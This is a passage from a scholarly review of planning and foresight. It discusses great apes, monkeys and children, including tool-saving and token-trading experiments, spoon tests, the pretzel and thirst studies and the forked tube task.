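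Comparing species is harder still. Only birds that were not afraid of the apparatus and had the patience for training reach a test, and these traits may differ between species for reasons unrelated to planning. When food lay beside the token, one raven took the token nearly twice as often as another, so the average for a group of four depends heavily on which birds took part.

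## Planning in great apes

Kabadayi and Osvath adapted their raven tests from earlier work with great apes, which are much more closely related to us than ravens are. If apes save tools and trade tokens much as people do, human planning may have developed from abilities that our common ancestors already had. But the results vary widely between studies, and between animals in the same study.

### Saving a tool for an hour or a night

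In *Apes save tools for future use* (2006), Mulcahy and Call tested bonobos and orangutans that had learned to use a tool to get food from an apparatus. They blocked the apparatus and gave each ape five minutes in the room with two suitable tools and six unsuitable ones. The ape then went to a waiting room, and the experimenters removed everything it had left behind. An hour later they let it back in and unblocked the apparatus. It could get the food only if it had taken a suitable tool out and brought it back.

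In the trial-by-trial results that Scarf and colleagues list, the orangutan Dokana succeeded on 15 of 16 trials, Toba on 7 and Walter on 6. Among the bonobos, Kuno succeeded on 7, Limbuko on 5 and Joey on 2. Scarf and colleagues estimate that an ape would succeed by luck on about 2 of 16 trials, assuming a one-in-four chance of picking a suitable tool and an even chance of carrying it back. The even chance is a guess, but Dokana's score is too high for luck on any plausible assumption. The apes together succeeded on 19 of their first 48 trials and 23 of their last 48, so practice during the test made little difference overall.

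In a second experiment, the wait lasted 14 hours, including a night's sleep, and the apes still did better than the baseline. In a third, they chose a tool with no apparatus in sight, which Mulcahy and Call also counted as a success. *Planning Primates* (Osvath, 2010) reports a more mixed result. The apes took the right tool more often than chance, but the difference between the suitable and unsuitable tools they brought back was not statistically significant.

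The fourth experiment was the control that Lind's model fitted badly, in which apes could earn a reward by bringing back the tool without using it. According to Science News' *Mental Leap*, two of the four apes never brought it and the other two seldom did. Mulcahy and Call concluded that apes in the earlier experiments had taken the tool because they had a use for it. However, Osvath notes that the control apes were different animals that did not know what the tool was for. They therefore lacked both a reason to plan and the other apes' history of earning food with the tool, and either could explain why they seldom brought it. The control proposed for the crows, in which the animal learns that the apparatus is gone, would avoid this problem.

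### A straw or a grape

In 2008 Mathias and Helena Osvath published a test in which apes had to give up food to get a tool. The apes were two chimpanzees, Linda and Maria Magdalena, and an orangutan, Naong, at Furuvik Zoo in Sweden. Each had one practice trial, in which it sucked fruit soup out of a box through a plastic hose. In the test, an experimenter offered the ape the hose and three useless objects, and it could take one. The ape could not see the soup's usual location from the room where it chose. It then spent 70 minutes with its group before it could reach the box and half a litre of soup.

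In the first experiment the apes nearly always chose the hose, and they got the soup on 11 or 12 of 14 trials each. Most failures happened because another ape took the hose or because it got damaged. The second experiment added a grape, the apes' favourite fruit, to the tray. In the third, an ape that had just taken a hose could choose again from a tray with another hose and a grape. The fourth replaced the hose with a different new object on each trial, such as a rigid pipe, that would also work as a straw. Osvath gives these scores:

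| What the ape chose | Linda | Maria Magdalena | Naong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hose, with no food on the tray | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| The hose, with a grape on the tray | 8 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| The grape, when already holding a hose | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| A new object that works as a straw | 10 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 11 of 12 |

The Osvaths expected an animal that cannot plan to always take the grape, and they compared the results in the second row with that baseline. All three apes passed by this standard. But the associative model also allows an animal to choose a tool over immediately available food if the tool's learned value is high enough.

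The Osvaths used the third experiment to exclude this explanation. They reasoned that if the hose were attractive in itself, the apes would have kept choosing it about as often as before. As with the ravens, the result rules out a fixed value for the hose but not one that depends on the situation, since an ape that already holds a hose has never gained anything from a second one. It is also unclear whether a planner would always take the grape, because the apes lost about a fifth of their tools while waiting and it would have made sense to take a spare now and then.

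The fourth experiment is the most persuasive. The apes could look at the new objects but not handle them. Three untrained apes picked the working object on only 2, 3 and 3 of 12 trials, which is about chance level. All three trained apes chose correctly on the first trial. Five of their six errors came on two trials, which suggests that certain objects were hard to judge rather than that the apes were learning as they went. Suddendorf, Corballis and Emma Collier-Baker thought that habit and present desires could explain the other three experiments, but conceded that this one was hard to explain without granting apes some foresight.

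The apes' choices could also reflect an understanding of how straws work, which is more than habit but less than foresight. All the working objects were long enough and had holes at both ends, so an ape that understands straws might recognise one without thinking of the soup it will meet later. The psychologists William Roberts and Miranda Feeney raised this objection and proposed a test. Apes would learn over several days that soup arrives at 12:10 and honey at 13:20, and at 11:00 would choose between a straw for the soup and a stick for the honey. Osvath, with Caroline Raby and Nicola Clayton, replied that an ape could pass by knowing as a general fact that soup comes before honey. That is true, but an ape that passed would still be doing more than recognising a straw, because it would have to take account of which occasion came first.

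In a pilot study, Osvath tested whether an orangutan would prepare for a desire it did not feel at the time. Keepers measured how much soup a male would drink before he was full, then put out that amount three times a day beside one of two enclosures, in an unpredictable order. To get the next helping, the orangutan had to keep his hose just after drinking his fill. He did so for three days, until the experimenters stopped because he was taking in too many calories. This is weak evidence against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, because it was one successful trial with one animal. He may have kept the hose simply because he valued it.

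### Trading tokens

The results with tokens conflict. In 2008 Valérie Dufour and Elisabeth Sterck taught chimpanzees to hand a person a particular object in return for food. They then gave the chimpanzees ten minutes in a room with that object and others, and offered to trade an hour later in another room. The chimpanzees brought the right object and traded it no more often than expected by chance.

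Osvath and Persson (2013), in *Great apes can defer exchange*, tested two chimpanzees, Manda and Maria Magdalena, and two orangutans, Naong and Dunja, at Furuvik. Each ape had to take a strip of metal, the token, and trade it 15 minutes later with a different person in another place. In one version the ape took a single object from a tray that a person held out, and in the other it could collect objects freely from the floor. With the tray, Naong took and later traded the token on 11 of 13 trials and Manda on 9 of 13. With free choice, Naong and Maria Magdalena each succeeded on 7 of 12 trials and Manda on 6. Dunja took the token from the tray on 11 of 14 trials but never traded it, because she took it to a male who kept it.

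Several differences between the two studies might explain the conflict.

- **How the apes chose.** Osvath and Persson suspected that free choice was more confusing than a tray. But their apes succeeded both ways, so this is unlikely to be the main reason.
- **Competing objects.** Some of the other objects in Dufour and Sterck's room had links with food. When the experimenters removed everything except the token, however, the chimpanzees did hardly any better.
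- **Length of the wait.** Dufour and Sterck's chimpanzees waited four times as long. Osvath and Persson think the exact time matters little once it exceeds short-term memory, but they did not test longer waits.
- **Experience of trading.** Keepers at Furuvik routinely buy back stray objects from the apes with food, so the apes may have learned that people are reliable partners. Dunja had lived there for only a year, which fits this explanation, but her previous keepers said that she had often traded with them too.

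Experience and the length of the wait seem to be the most likely causes, and an experiment could separate their effects by varying one and holding the other fixed. The conflict also extends beyond these two studies. In 2014 Bourjade and colleagues reported that bonobos and orangutans could plan for a token exchange but chimpanzees could not. The positive evidence for chimpanzees therefore comes from two animals at one zoo.

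Even the successes may not involve planning. Osvath and Persson accept that an ape might pick up the token because it had often earned food, and later hand it over because somebody asked, without connecting the two acts. This fits Manda's behaviour with free choice fairly well, since she carried the token out of the room on all 12 trials but handed it over on only half of them. But Dufour and Sterck's chimpanzees had also earned plenty of food with their token and still failed, so reward alone is not enough for success.

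### Why monkeys fail

Monkeys have done much worse than apes on similar tests. Six long-tailed macaques failed every trial of a spoon test, although they had to wait only five minutes. Osvath and Persson say that long-tailed macaques would not carry a tool for later use without extensive training, even with immediate cues from the reward. Brown capuchins and Tonkean macaques failed the token test.

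The macaques scored so low that their failures suggest a problem other than planning, though they could also mark a step in the ape lineage after its split from the monkeys. Scarf and colleagues estimate that a macaque would succeed by chance in one of every six trials. A single animal would then have about a 4.5% chance of failing all 17 trials, and six animals would almost never all do so. The macaques therefore did worse than if they had picked up and carried objects at random, perhaps because they seldom carry objects at all.

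A failed test can mislead researchers about what an animal understands, as happened with gibbons. Gibbons did worse than other apes at using a stick to pull in food, which suggested that they did not understand what the stick could do. In *Why might animals remember?*, Boyle and Brown (2024) explain that gibbons spend most of their lives in trees and have hands poorly suited to picking things up from the ground. When experimenters put the objects at shoulder height, the gibbons did as well as other apes.

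Many apes fail as completely as the macaques did. Dufour and Sterck also gave ten chimpanzees a tool test with a one-hour wait, and Scarf and colleagues report that seven of them failed all 17 trials. The other three succeeded on 5, 5 and 7 trials. If macaques were as likely as these chimpanzees to succeed at least once, there would still be about a 12% chance that all six macaques would fail every trial. So the two studies alone are weak evidence that macaques lack something chimpanzees have.

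Monkeys show some preparation over short periods. In experiments that Osvath reviews, monkeys chose between a small and a large helping of food that made them thirsty, and got water back sooner if they took the small one. Squirrel monkeys came to prefer the small helping when it meant waiting 30 minutes for water instead of three hours. Rhesus monkeys did so only when the shorter wait was under a minute. Since the squirrel monkeys' preference changed gradually over many trials, they may have learned from being thirsty rather than foreseen their thirst.

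Long-tailed macaques can also trade. Leca, Gunst and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of object-robbing and object/food-bartering behaviours*, describe free-ranging macaques at a temple in Bali that steal visitors' belongings and return them for food. In the laboratory, the same species rarely gave up a piece of food to get a larger one later, but Stolla and Keupp (2024), in *The effect of reward value on the performance of long-tailed macaques*, suspect that holding a very attractive piece discouraged the monkeys from trading. These findings show that a macaque's failure can depend on the task, though neither shows planning. This weakens Kabadayi and Osvath's argument, based on monkeys' failures, that planning arose separately in apes and birds.

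### Tools and stones outside the laboratory

Wild chimpanzees often arrive at a termite nest carrying a tool. In *Planning abilities of wild chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) in tool-using contexts*, Musgrave, Koni and colleagues (2023) studied video from the Goualougo Triangle in the Republic of Congo. The chimpanzees there fish for termites with fragile plant stems, and at underground nests they first make a hole with a strong stick. Adults arrived with 120 of the 143 stems they used, but only 4 of the 21 sticks. They picked up most of the sticks at the nest, where a stick can last for months. They also brought none of the 16 twigs they used to clear holes in above-ground nests, a job almost any twig can do.

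A sensible planner would carry a stem to the nest but not a stick if the nest already had one. A chimpanzee could also learn this one tool at a time, because carrying a stem has usually been rewarded, while carrying a stick to a nest that already has one has brought nothing extra. The chimpanzee may also want termites when it picks the stem, and its walk may be short. The nearest suitable plant grew about 6 metres from the nest on average, and at Mahale in Tanzania, the longest carry that Musgrave and colleagues mention was about 70 metres.

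Hammer choice among chimpanzees in the Taï forest is harder to explain as a separate habit for each tool. They crack nuts on fixed anvils, and choose heavier hammers when the anvil is near and lighter ones when it is far away, even if they cannot see it. The choice seems to require knowing where the anvil is, but it does not require imagining the future, because an accurate mental map of the present would be enough.

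At Furuvik Zoo, a chimpanzee called Santino collected stones to throw at visitors. In June 1997, keepers noticed a sharp increase in his throwing and found piles of stones on his island, along the shore facing the public. A keeper hid and watched him on five mornings, and each day Santino took stones from the moat before the zoo opened and threw some of them when the crowds came. The next year he began to knock on the island's concrete rocks, which sound hollow where frost has loosened the surface, and to break off pieces to throw. Keepers saw him collect stones at least 50 times and make concrete missiles at least 18 times.

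Osvath stressed that Santino was always calm when he collected stones and agitated when he threw them, so he seemed to be preparing for a state he was not yet in. No visitors were there to prompt him while he collected, and he stored no stones in the months when the zoo was closed. Roberts and Feeney objected that he might know only that visitors come, without foreseeing a particular visit, and that a planner would have built up a large supply before opening day. Osvath answered that the keepers cleaned the island daily.

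Habit could explain why Santino kept piling up stones, since conditioned reinforcement could make stones on the shore rewarding. Habit less clearly explains the first piles, because loose stones were rare on the shore until he fetched them. But nobody recorded how the first piles came about, and most of the later evidence is three keepers' recollections over ten years. It was too dangerous to let him throw freely for an experiment. The case is good evidence that Santino prepared hours ahead, but not of how he came to do so.

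Wild male orangutans give loud "long calls" that other orangutans can hear from far away. *Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction* reports that these calls indicate where a male will travel over about the next day, and that listeners adjust their own movements. A simpler explanation than planning is that a male calls in the direction he is already heading and then keeps going. Listeners could use the call whether or not he had a destination in mind. The match between call and route would be better evidence of planning if it held on days when he changed course after calling. The researchers think the findings strongly suggest planning, but they leave open how the males do it.

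### How far ape planning reaches

Apes can succeed in planning experiments even after long delays. They succeeded after 14 hours in Mulcahy and Call's experiment, and the orangutan with the hose kept it for three days. None of these experiments found a delay at which apes begin to fail. As with ravens, though, a long delay may test memory more than foresight.

The number of steps is a clearer limit. Martin-Ordas, Schumacher and Call (2012), in *Sequential Tool Use in Great Apes*, found that apes spontaneously used up to three tools in a row, using one tool to reach the next. But the food was in front of them as they worked, and each success gave them the next tool. Preparing several tools beforehand seems harder. Bräuer and Call (2015), in *Apes Produce Tools for Future Use*, gave 25 apes eight minutes to split wooden boards into sticks before opening an apparatus for one or two minutes.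 Depending on the condition, an ape needed eight sticks, one or none.

The apes made sticks in advance mainly when they needed them, which is hard to explain if they just liked making sticks. But when they needed eight, they made fewer than two on average, and they did not make more in advance when given less time at the apparatus. They may have been unable to plan how many sticks they would need, or they may have seen little reason to, since the most skilful could make another in five to ten seconds and apes often got most of the food anyway. The apparatus was also in view throughout, so the test provides little evidence about whether apes can prepare for a problem that is not in front of them.

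Apes prepare in a wider range of ways than any one experiment shows. *An Orangutan Hangs Up a Tool for Future Use* (Mulcahy, 2018) reports that an orangutan hung up a heavy or awkward tool mostly when he would soon need it again. *Bonobos innovate, plan, and transmit tool use* reports that some bonobos in a semi-naturalistic group arrived at a feeding device already carrying tools or materials for making them. Most of this evidence comes from different animals, but Naong kept a hose, gave up grapes for it, recognised new straws and traded tokens. His record is better evidence of a general ability than separate successes by several apes, though he had unusually long experience of choosing objects in experiments.

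On present evidence, ape planning looks continuous with the simpler kinds of human planning. Apes range from complete failure to near-perfect success on the same task, and people also find it hard to prepare for several steps at once, like the adults who forgot one of two tools. Ape and human planning could still differ in kind on more complex tasks. In nearly all of these tests, an ape prepared one object for one familiar occasion, so the results don't show whether it could prepare for several needs at once or for a situation it had never met.

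## When children save what they will need later

Critics of the ape studies asked for tests that use a single trial on a new problem. Psychologists can give children such tests because an experimenter can tell children that they will return to the problem. Children usually begin to pass these tests at about four, and many researchers have concluded that foresight emerges at that age. But estimates from other tasks range from three to seven.

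### A locked box in another room

In 2011 Suddendorf, Nielsen and von Gehlen showed three- and four-year-olds a box with a specially shaped keyhole. Each child opened it twice with the matching key and got a sticker each time. The experimenter then swapped the key for a broken one, showed that it did not work, and took the child to another room to play. After 15 minutes, the child could pick one of four keys to take back. Scarf and colleagues report that 65% of the four-year-olds and 29% of the three-year-olds chose the right key. Guessing would give 25%.

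The younger children had not simply misunderstood the problem. *Foresight beyond the very next event* (Redshaw and Suddendorf, 2013) describes a further experiment, from 2011, that used a locked box and a puppet that wanted a banana. Some children chose from three objects straight away, on the other side of the room and without looking back, and nearly all of them chose correctly at both ages. After 15 minutes in another room, only the four-year-olds did better than chance, with 58% correct compared with 33% expected from guessing.

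Scarf's group found a similar pattern with a locked treasure chest that children dug up in a sandbox. A day later, four-year-olds chose a key over a wind-up toy and a bouncy ball more often than chance, but three-year-olds did not. The group then tested other three-year-olds after delays of 0, 15 and 30 minutes, and their scores fell steadily as the delay grew.

This suggests that three-year-olds fail because they forget the problem. *Assessing the role of memory in preschoolers' performance on episodic foresight tasks* (Atance and Sommerville, 2014) tested this by asking children, after they had chosen, what they remembered. Older children chose and remembered better, but age made no significant difference to the choices after controlling for memory. So at least part of what improves around age four is memory of a past event. The improvement is still relevant to foresight, since the girl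 in Tulving's story also had to remember the party.

### Are ravens better than four-year-olds?

Kabadayi and Osvath claimed that their ravens did better on first trials than the 24 children in Redshaw and Suddendorf's experiment, who had just turned four. Each child opened a box with a square key, then found that the key did not fit a second box, which had a triangular hole. After the child had spent 15 minutes in another room, the experimenter turned over a five-minute sand-timer and said that they would go back when the sand ran out. The child put one of six objects in a bucket to take along. Redshaw and Suddendorf also used a version of the puppet problem.

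Half the children chose correctly, compared with 92% when there was no delay. Six children explained their choice by saying what the object would be for, and all six had chosen correctly. Six of the other 18 chose correctly, which was not significantly better than guessing.

| | Four-year-olds | Ravens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the first trial | 12 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Objects on offer | 6 | 4 |
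| Earlier use of the right object | None | 5 rewarded uses of the stone, or 35 trades of the token |
| Other objects on offer | Keys of other shapes, or other toy foods | Useless objects |
| Wait before choosing | 15 minutes | 1 hour |
| Wait after choosing | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Knew they would return | The experimenter told them | They had to expect it from experience |

The comparison is not a fair test of foresight. The ravens' task was harder because they waited longer and had no instructions, but they had already earned food with the right object, whereas the children had to work out that a key they had never used would fit. Practice may not fully explain the difference, because the four-year-olds in 2011 had used a matching key twice and still got only 65% right. But those children were choosing between keys that differed only in shape, while the ravens had to tell a useful object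 from useless ones. A fairer experiment would give children the same practice and the same kind of alternatives as the ravens.

### Two tokens that had both worked

In all these tests, only one object matched the problem. A child who remembers a triangular hole might pick the triangular key because it looks right, without thinking about going back. *The role of association in pre-schoolers' solutions to "spoon tests" of future planning* (Dickerson, Ainge and Seed, 2018) tested whether such an association could explain children's success.

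*Are four-year-olds able to plan for the future?*, from the University of St Andrews, describes an experiment in which children learned to operate two vending machines, one with a triangular token and the other with a square one. The researchers then took the triangle machine away. Later, the children could choose a triangle, a square or another shape. Most children aged five to seven took the square, which they would soon be able to use. Four-year-olds were as likely to take the triangle as the square, although they could remember which problem they had seen.

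So a four-year-old who passes the usual test may be relying on association, which means the test cannot establish that foresight emerges at four. It might still emerge then, because four-year-olds may struggle to act for the future without being distracted by things that are valuable now, as Amanda Seed, one of the experimenters, suggests. A child with this difficulty could foresee the square machine and still reach for the triangle. Success at five does not prove foresight either, because a child could choose the square just by knowing that the triangle machine is gone.

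Miller, Frohnwieser and colleagues (2020), in *A novel test of flexible planning in relation to executive function*, got a different result with a similar test. The 87 children learned to get stickers from one device with a pencil and from another with a paperclip. Each child then looked at one of the devices for ten seconds, went to another place, and chose between the two tools. There was a wait before the choice and another after it, one lasting two minutes and the other five. The experimenters gave no spoken hint about returning to the device. Three-year-olds chose the right tool 55% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing, while four- and five-year-olds did so about 75% of the time.

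Miller and colleagues suggest that their four-year-olds may have passed because the delays were short. The children had also practised choosing between the tools and returning to a device after a wait. Four-year-olds can therefore choose between two rewarded objects under favourable conditions. As with the crows that took a similar test, remembering the device might have been enough to bring the right tool to mind.

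### Packing for a waterfall

Even three-year-olds do well if they do not have to remember an earlier problem. In 2005 Cristina Atance and Andrew Meltzoff showed children photographs of places such as a desert or a waterfall and asked them to pretend they were going there and to choose one of three things to take. *How do episodic and semantic memory contribute to episodic foresight* reports scores of 74% at three, 91% at four and 97% at five.

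Some of the wrong answers also matched the scene. Moffett, Moll and FitzGibbon (2017) report that children mostly chose a raincoat for the waterfall even when they could have taken rocks. So the children were not just matching objects to scenery. But a child may know that people wear raincoats near water without imagining herself getting wet. *Self-projection in middle childhood* describes a later version of the task that used places children were unlikely to know, such as a sandy desert road, so that general knowledge would help less.

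Another task resembles the test in which scrub-jays stored food in the room where they had been given no breakfast. Preschoolers visited two rooms, one with toys and one without, and could then leave toys in one of them for their next visit. Four- and five-year-olds chose the room without toys, but three-year-olds did not. A preference for spreading things evenly could also explain this choice, as it could for the jays.

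### Thirsty today, thirsty tomorrow

Children do much worse when their needs will change. In *Preschoolers' Current Desires Warp Their Choices for the Future*, Atance and Meltzoff (2006) gave some three- to five-year-olds pretzels to make them thirsty, then asked whether they would like pretzels or water, either now or tomorrow. The University of Washington reports that almost all of these children wanted water, even for tomorrow. Children who had not eaten pretzels strongly preferred pretzels, whether for now or for tomorrow. In a later study by Caitlin Mahy, thirsty children went back to choosing pretzels for tomorrow soon after a drink of water, so they had not just grown tired of pretzels.

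Redshaw and Suddendorf suggest that people usually prepare for the future by imagining their present selves in it. This works for a locked box, because the same key will open it whatever mood the child is in. It fails when the person will have changed by then.

Adults may make the same mistake. Kramer, Goldfarb and colleagues (2016), in *These Pretzels Are Making Me Thirsty*, gave pretzels to 89 people and asked what they would want the next day. Only 17% of nine-year-olds, 31% of twelve-year-olds and 21% of adults chose pretzels, compared with 66% of a separate group of adults who had not eaten any pretzels.

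However, Mazachowsky, McKenzie and colleagues (2021), in *“These pretzels are making me thirsty” so I’ll have water tomorrow*, repeated the experiment with 198 adults, randomly assigning them to eat pretzels or sit quietly. Among those who had eaten pretzels, 20% chose pretzels, compared with 21% of those who had not. Thirstier adults in both groups were more likely to choose water, but eating pretzels made no difference to the choice, so adults may simply like water. These results cannot show whether the error is weaker in adults than in children.

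Adults do predict better than young children when somebody else is thirsty. In *What will you want tomorrow?*, preschoolers heard that a woman had eaten salty crisps and was very thirsty, and had to say what she would want now or tomorrow. The children mispredicted what she would want tomorrow even though they were not thirsty themselves, and adults did not. Young children's own thirst therefore does not fully explain their difficulty.

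Preschoolers therefore often fail the kind of test that the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis suggests, so an animal's failure on one is weak evidence that it lacks foresight altogether.

### Saving without a prompt

In a spoon test, an experimenter lays out the objects and asks the child to choose one, whereas the girl in Tulving's story took her spoon to bed without being prompted. Atance, Ayson and Martin-Ordas (2023), in *Moving beyond “Spoon” tasks*, argue that this kind of unprompted preparation develops later, perhaps at six or seven.

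Prompts made a large difference in several studies. In one, 14% of three- to five-year-olds remembered to pick up a bag of things they had chosen for a later problem, but 75% did when the experimenter asked what they should bring. In another, children had a few marbles to spend on a small game now or a better one afterwards. Three- to five-year-olds saved very few unless somebody mentioned that they could. In a third, children learned that they would take a test on one of three games, then had a chance to play all three. Seven-year-olds went first to the game they needed to practise, whereas six-year-olds did so only if the experimenter mentioned preparing.

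Children often fail to use an object even after choosing it. When Dickerson and colleagues brought children back to the machine and gave no prompt, between 9% and 37% of those aged three to six used their token, compared with 70% of seven-year-olds. Some of the younger children may have been waiting for permission.

At home, children may have little reason to prepare for the future themselves. In Ayson and Atance's *Children's mental time travel into the future* (2024), ten mothers spent a week noting whenever their children, aged three to seven, spoke or acted with the future in mind. Of 215 instances from 12 children, 204 were statements or questions and only 11 were actions. Children often asked a parent for help or information. The study is small, and one child supplied 70 of the instances, but it suggests that children can think often about the future while leaving the preparation to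 someone else.

Making the right object is also harder than choosing it. In *Innovating for the future*, Ockerby, Redshaw and Suddendorf (2024) showed children a bucket stuck in a tube. Elsewhere, the children chose one of five pictured shapes and bent a pipe cleaner into that shape to take back. Guessing would produce the necessary hook 20% of the time. Three of 15 three-year-olds, three of 21 four-year-olds and eight of 19 five-year-olds made the hook. Only the five-year-olds did better than chance, though the groups were small and the researchers found no significant overall trend with age.

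### A timetable that moves with the task

| What the child has to do | Youngest age at which children usually succeed |
|---|---|
| Choose something for an imagined trip, with a picture in view | 3 |
| Choose an object straight after seeing the problem | 3 |
| Choose it after 15 minutes in another room | 4 |
| Leave toys in the room that has none | 4 |
| Choose between two rewarded tools after a few minutes | 4 |
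| Choose between two rewarded tokens when one machine has gone | 5 |
| Name the object needed, with nothing in view | 5 |
| Make a hook for a later problem | 5 |
| Practise for a coming test after a prompt | 6 |
| Practise for it without a prompt | 7 |
| Choose for tomorrow while thirsty | No clear improvement up to 13 |

"Usually succeed" here mostly means that the group beat chance, so at some of these ages many individual children still failed.

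Memory demands raise the age at which children pass from three to four, since three-year-olds fail a problem they can otherwise solve if they have to wait 15 minutes. Verbal demands can raise it to five. Only five-year-olds beat chance when experimenters hid the objects and asked an open question, such as what fruit would be good to bring back. Many children aged four and under also do not understand instructions with phrases such as "in five minutes", so Redshaw and Suddendorf used a sand-timer.

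The number of options changes the score even if the children's ability stays the same. Suppose a share *k* of the children know the answer and the rest guess among *n* objects. The share who choose correctly is then

*k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*.

The four-year-olds who scored 58% with three objects and those who scored 50% with six would both have *k* close to 40%. The extra objects explain the lower score, so the extra five-minute wait may have had no effect.

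More options also make it easier to show that a group is doing better than chance. If 40% of children know the answer and the rest guess, 70% will choose correctly from two objects and 50% from six. With 24 children, the result would be significant (one-sided, at the 5% level) about 97% of the time with six objects but only 56% of the time with two. A researcher who offers two objects could therefore miss an ability that a researcher who offers six would detect in the same children, and conclude that it emerges at a later age.

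Nearly all of these experiments gave each child only one or two trials, at a single age, so the rise from 29% at three to 65% at four does not show whether individual children change suddenly or gradually.

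## Preparing for more than one possible future

In nearly all the tests so far, the subject prepares for one event it has good reason to expect. Seed and Dickerson (2016), in *Future thinking*, object that such tests leave out the uncertainty of real futures, because experimenters train the subject to expect what will happen or tell it. A traveller who doesn't know what the weather will be may pack both a raincoat and sunglasses, although she will probably need only one.

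### One ball and two exits

In 2016 Redshaw and Suddendorf published the forked tube task, a test of this kind of preparation that needs almost no instructions. An experimenter drops a ball into an upright pipe that forks into two exits, and the child tries to catch it. The experimenter chooses the exit with a hidden platform, so the child cannot tell where the ball will come out. A missed ball rolls away down a ramp. The child watches a few balls fall and then has 12 chances to catch one, without being told that she could use both hands.

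To pass, a child has to cover both exits, even though the ball will come out of only one. A child who just predicts that it will come out on the left puts a hand there and catches about half the balls. She may switch to the right after a miss, but she is still preparing for only one possible outcome at a time.

On the first trial, none of the two-year-olds covered both exits, and many of the three-year-olds didn't either. Most four-year-olds did, and continued to on later trials. Turan-Küçük and Kibbe (2024) used this study to plan their own, *Three-year-olds’ ability to plan for mutually exclusive future possibilities*, and took the rates to be 38% at three and 80% at four.

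As in a spoon test, the first trial matters most, because later success may come from learning. If catching a ball is worth 1, then in Lind's associative model the value of covering one exit settles around 0.5, because that catches the ball half the time, and the value of covering both settles at 1. With the exploration parameter at 5, a learner with these values covers both exits 86% of the time and only one the rest of the time. Some of the younger children behaved rather like this, beginning to cover both exits partway through and later going back to covering one.

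### Two balls that are certain to fall

Young children might fail because they cannot coordinate their hands, or because they cannot keep two outcomes in mind at once. Redshaw, Leamy and colleagues (2018), in *Young children's capacity to imagine and prepare for certain and uncertain future outcomes*, tested both explanations with 32 children aged two and a half. They added a second apparatus with two separate pipes side by side, and dropped a ball down each pipe at the same time. The child again needed a hand under each exit, but now both balls were certain to arrive. Each child had 12 trials with each apparatus, and half the children began with the forked tube.

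| | Forked tube | Two pipes |
|---|---|---|
| **Children who began with the forked tube** | | |
| Covered both exits on every trial | 2 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Never covered both exits | 10 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| **Children who began with the two pipes** | | |
| Covered both exits at least once | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Covered both, then went back to one | 9 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

Children who began with the two pipes covered both exits about as often on the forked tube, but more than half did so unreliably. Redshaw and colleagues think the children had got used to using two hands and carried the habit over. The researchers also checked whether children were simply using one hand for each ball they had seen in the demonstration, and found no sign of it.

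These results show that most children of this age can use both hands and can prepare for two events, but not quite that they fail with the forked tube because of uncertainty. The right action is also easier to think of with two balls, because there is one hand for each ball. Suddendorf, Watson and colleagues (2020) found the same contrast in three-year-olds, and the same alternative explanation applies.

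Children without a Western upbringing develop this ability at similar ages. *Young Children From Three Diverse Cultures Spontaneously and Consistently Prepare for Alternative Future Possibilities* (Redshaw, Suddendorf and colleagues, 2019) reports on 193 children aged three to six, from a Western city and two small, isolated communities, who each completed six trials. Some three-year-olds in all three places prepared for both outcomes, and most of the oldest children did so on every trial. The age at which a group came close to a perfect score varied somewhat between cultures. The researchers suggest that the ability may come with normal maturation. That may be right, but children everywhere also spend their first years dropping and catching things, so shared experience could also explain the similar ages.

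### Why young children cover one exit

Redshaw and Suddendorf think younger children lack metarepresentation, the ability to think about their own representations. On this account, a child who passes the task starts by imagining the ball coming out on the left. She then realises that this is only what she expects and might be wrong, so she covers the right as well. In Tomasello's scheme, this would require the reflective tier.

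If they are right, children who pass the forked tube task should also tend to pass false-belief tasks, such as the one about Sally's marble. The evidence so far is mixed. In preliminary results from China and Germany, the two abilities were correlated in both countries, but after the researchers controlled for age, the correlation remained only in the Chinese sample. Seed and Dickerson also doubt that metarepresentation is necessary. They mention apes that pointed to both cups when they were unsure which held more. An animal can respond to uncertainty in this way without thinking about its own predictions.

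The psychologists Brian Leahy and Susan Carey propose instead that young children imagine one outcome and treat it as a fact. *LDS Newsletter 2019*, from Harvard's developmental psychology laboratory, illustrates how adults differ with the example of a waiter who forgets whether a customer asked for milk or cream and brings both. Young children in a similar position guess without realizing it, and then "assume that they know".

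Leahy tested this with two slides, one straight and one forked. An experimenter held a marble over each slide, and the child had one container to catch one of the marbles. The straight slide is the only safe choice. But a child who guesses that the marble in the forked slide will come out on the left, and treats that guess as a fact, sees two safe choices and should pick the straight slide only half the time. According to Turan-Küçük and Kibbe, three- and four-year-olds chose the straight slide on most trials, but both ages sometimes put the container under a branch of the forked slide. So at most, some of the children treated guesses as facts, or all of them did so some of the time.

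In their letter *Could It Be So?*, Carey, Leahy and colleagues (2020) agree with Redshaw and Suddendorf that a fundamental change happens at around four, and that an animal or a young child can be uncertain without representing possibilities as possibilities. The two groups differ about where the new ability comes from. Redshaw and Suddendorf trace it to metarepresentation in general, whereas Leahy and Carey suggest that learning a language helps children construct concepts such as "possible". On either theory, there would be a threshold in mechanism.

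Turan-Küçük and Kibbe disagree with both. They suspect that many three-year-olds know the ball could come out of either exit but do not think of a single action that covers both exits. Such a child might think of two separate actions, covering the left exit and covering the right, and then pick one.

In a 2006 experiment that fits this suggestion, Sarah Beck and colleagues asked children aged three to five to lay out mats for a toy mouse that could come down either side of a forked slide. Fewer than half of the children put a mat on each side. Yet they could say where the mouse would have ended up if it had gone the other way, so they seem to have known about the possibility they failed to prepare for. However, the instructions were complicated, and thinking about what might have happened may be easier once one outcome has occurred.

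### Watching two players

In their first experiment to test this idea, Turan-Küçük and Kibbe showed 50 three- and four-year-olds videos of two women, Suzy and Jane, catching a marble from the tube. Suzy put a hand under each exit. Jane put both hands under one exit, the left in one video and the right in the other. The researchers had both women catch the marble every time so that the children could not choose between them by their success. When asked who would catch the marble "for sure", 83% of three-year-olds and 88% of four-year-olds chose Suzy.

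In the second experiment, another 96 children tried to catch a marble themselves. Half of them watched the videos of Suzy and Jane first.

| Covered both exits on the first trial | Three-year-olds | Four-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the videos | 6 of 24 (25%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| After the videos | 17 of 24 (71%) | 20 of 24 (83%) |

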